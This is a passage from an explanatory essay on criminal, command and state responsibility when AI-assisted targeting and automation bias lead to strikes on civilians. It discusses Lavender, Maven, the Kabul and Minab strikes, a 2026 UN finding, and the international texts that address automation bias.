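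The statute of the International Criminal Court takes a similar approach. A mistake of fact removes criminal responsibility only if it means the accused lacked the state of mind the crime requires. The war crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to attack them, so on a strict reading someone who sincerely takes civilians for fighters does not commit it, however foolish the belief. But judges may treat the foolishness of a belief as evidence that the accused did not sincerely hold it.

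The opposing view is that a soldier who knew of a serious risk and ignored it should not escape punishment by saying he hoped for the best. Hathaway and Khan found that international courts have been inconsistent, but that several have treated recklessness as enough for criminal intent. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so an officer who carelessly never thinks of it is negligent, and even most people who accept recklessness as enough would not call her a war criminal.

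| What the officer knew about the school | Crime if the law requires intent or knowledge? | Crime if recklessness is enough? | Has the state broken its duty to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that it was a school | Yes | Yes | The attack is unlawful whatever checks it made |
| Knew of a serious risk and went ahead | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if someone skipped a feasible check |
| Should have seen the risk but didn't | No | No | Yes, if someone skipped a feasible check |
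| Made every feasible check and was still wrong | No | No | No |

An operator affected by automation bias will usually belong in the third row. Coco considers a case in which the Patriot crew shot down a civilian aircraft instead of a Tornado. He worries that excessive trust could leave an operator without the state of mind that a war crime requires, making it even harder to hold anyone accountable. But he thinks an operator who notices the machine's error and lets the attack continue because it suits him could clearly be guilty, since he acts intentionally.

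The less an officer knows about her software's failures, therefore, the safer she is from prosecution. If her training has taught her that the system does not flag old data, and she approves a target without checking the date, a prosecutor can argue more convincingly that she knew the risk and accepted it.

Commanders who choose the software may be at greater legal risk than the people who use it. The Israeli army reportedly knew that about one in ten names on Lavender's list was wrong. A commander who knows a list's error rate is mistaken only about which names are wrong, so whether he is reckless would depend on what checks he required and what they could catch. The Israeli military disputes the account of how little checking took place.

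### Does a bias excuse the person who has it?

The argument for an excuse is that people don't choose their biases. Coco notes that excessive trust in machines can be unconscious and affects experts as well as novices. If most competent officers with the same training, looking at the same screen, would have made the same mistake, it seems unfair to punish the one who happened to be on shift. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles from his own side's early-warning system was a false alarm. He deserves the credit he has received, but courts can't convict people for failing to judge as well as he did.

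The argument against treating bias as a complete excuse is that an officer has more control over what she checks than over what she perceives. After a warning about a white Corolla, she may be unable to stop one from looking sinister, but she can still ask for its number plate. Soldiers also accept professional duties partly because ordinary instincts are unreliable in war. And if bias were a complete excuse, staff would have a stronger defence the worse their army had prepared them.

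Both arguments are right, but about different parties. Automation bias is a good reason to be slow to convict an operator who followed her training, but not to clear the institution that trained her, because the institution can anticipate the bias and design around it.

The official response to the Kabul strike did not clearly distinguish the conduct of the people in the strike cell from the precautions the military took beforehand. The Air Force inquiry's finding of no legal violation may well be correct about the people in the cell, who sincerely believed they were stopping a bomber. But it doesn't show that the military had done everything feasible to ensure that a belief like theirs would be challenged.

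Hathaway and Khan argue that many such errors are not isolated accidents but come from flaws in the military's own procedures that it could have found and foreseen. The philosophers Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale likewise argue that foreseeable, repeated errors point to institutional fault. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the American military disciplined sixteen people but concluded that no war crime had occurred. Even when individuals deserve discipline, it can leave the next crew with the same procedures.

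The European Court of Human Rights divided responsibility in this way in *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot three IRA members who they believed were about to detonate a car bomb by remote control. None was carrying a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. The court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reason, what their superiors told them. By ten votes to nine, it still found that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. The case concerned human rights law in peacetime, where the standard for using force is stricter than in war, but after a mistaken strike an army could also consider separately whether the soldiers had good reason for their belief and whether their superiors had allowed enough for error.

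### Commanders and states

A commander can be criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if he knew, or should have known, about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But a subordinate must generally have committed a crime, and an operator who makes an honest mistake usually hasn't, so this rule usually doesn't cover the institutional failures behind such mistakes. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the commander himself committed a crime, for instance by ordering attacks that he knew were likely to hit civilians.

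States are easier to hold responsible in principle. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if the officer concerned had no criminal intent. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the rule of distinction when its forces honestly mistake civilians for fighters. Some argue that it does, because its forces attacked civilians, whatever they believed. Others reply that the rule forbids making civilians the *object* of an attack, and that an attacker who thinks he is aiming at fighters has not done this, at least if his belief was reasonable.

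The duty to verify avoids this dispute, since a state can break it without anyone intending harm. In 2004, a claims commission found Eritrea liable for bombs that hit a school and its neighbourhood in the Ethiopian city of Mekele in 1998. It held that Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions, but did not find that Eritrea had aimed at the school. The commission considered the inexperience of the people who programmed the aircraft's targeting computers and flew the missions. The case involved an aiming error rather than a misidentification, but the same article of the protocol covers both.

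In the part of the article on reform, which Hathaway wrote without Khan, she argues that more prosecutions would not reduce errors that come from faulty systems. She would put more weight on a state's legal obligation to correct systems that keep making the same mistakes. The article leaves open whether a state that uses an AI system has a duty to detect its errors and fix it. Article 57 seems to impose at least part of that duty, because an army that doesn't know how often its software is wrong can't tell how much more checking it needs to do.

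### The UN finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in the strikes that hit the Minab school and a sports complex in Lamerd, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to the two strikes, 22 of them in Lamerd. The remaining 156, at Minab, match the number in the most detailed list of the dead.

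UN inquiries of this kind usually apply the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". This is similar to what the International Criminal Court requires for an arrest warrant, and well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction. News headlines blurred the difference. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) had a second headline that the United States "may have" committed them, while Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* presented the crimes as established fact.

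The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and found no evidence of military use. Ynetnews quotes it as finding that the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which corresponds to the second row of the table. The mission also said that the failure to update intelligence went beyond simple negligence.

This is the most contestable step. The reported warnings about old intelligence support it, but the analyst who noticed the change to the site, the staff who ignored the warnings and the person who approved the target in Maven may all have been different people. An inquiry into a state can combine what they all knew and conclude that "the US" knew of the risk, but a criminal court would need to find at least one person who knew enough to be guilty.

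The word "indiscriminate" is also open to argument, because the missiles hit the building the Americans aimed at. In law, an attack can be indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, and the mission may have reasoned that forces who don't care whether a building is military fail that test. A defender could answer that the planners did aim at what they thought was a military objective, and that their failure to verify it breached Article 57 but was not in itself a war crime.

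The accounts also differ on what the planners thought was there. Ynetnews reports that, according to the mission, American intelligence placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. The officials who spoke about the Pentagon's investigation described a building with an outdated classification. Both may be true, but the planners would have needed different checks for each. A recent image could have shown that the building was a school, while confirming that a particular man was inside would have required much more recent intelligence.

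The report does not bind anyone, although courts may later use its evidence. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither response, as reported, addressed the evidence about the school. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" had attacked a girls' school intentionally. Even if that is true, it does not rule out a finding of recklessness.

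### Which texts deal with automation bias?

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the main international text that names automation bias and covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding, but it says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

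Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is an internal order that binds American defence staff but creates no obligations to other states. The January 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires training, and displays that trained operators can readily understand. The directive covers weapons that identify possible targets and show them to an operator, as a Patriot battery does, but exempts systems that are not weapons. Software like Maven, which helps plan strikes but doesn't fire anything, therefore appears to be exempt.

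The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) has gone further in naming the problem, but for a narrower class of machines. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), says that states "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias as much as possible. These measures are among the steps that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". In March 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked the experts in *Box IV* (2026) to delete that phrase so that the steps could become obligations.

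| Text | What it requires | Legally binding? | Covers software that only advises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Feasible checks, with no mention of automation bias | Yes, for states that have joined | Yes, because it covers every attack |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Training to reduce automation bias | No | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Training, understandable displays and human judgement | Only inside the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system |
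| UN experts' draft, December 2025 | Measures against automation bias | No | No |

The last answer in the table follows from the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. That definition excludes a system like Lavender, which produces names for people to approve. The exclusion is odd, because automation bias is a problem mainly where a person still has to decide.

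The experts adopted a final report by consensus in early September 2026, after several late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final report keeps a requirement of human control and judgement but drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These properties are much of what an operator would need to know to trust a machine the right amount. The measure on automation bias may still be in the final report. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, records Armenia welcoming the safeguards on bias in the draft circulated the day before the adoption.

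In another United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the final definition depends on what a system can do. On that reading, a Patriot battery that can fire automatically might meet the definition even while its crew is using manual mode. Turkey stated for the record that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, and that references to human control do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

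The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, then gave experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the path to a binding instrument is "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Unless states widen the instrument beyond autonomous weapons, an analyst approving names from a list will still have to look to Article 57.
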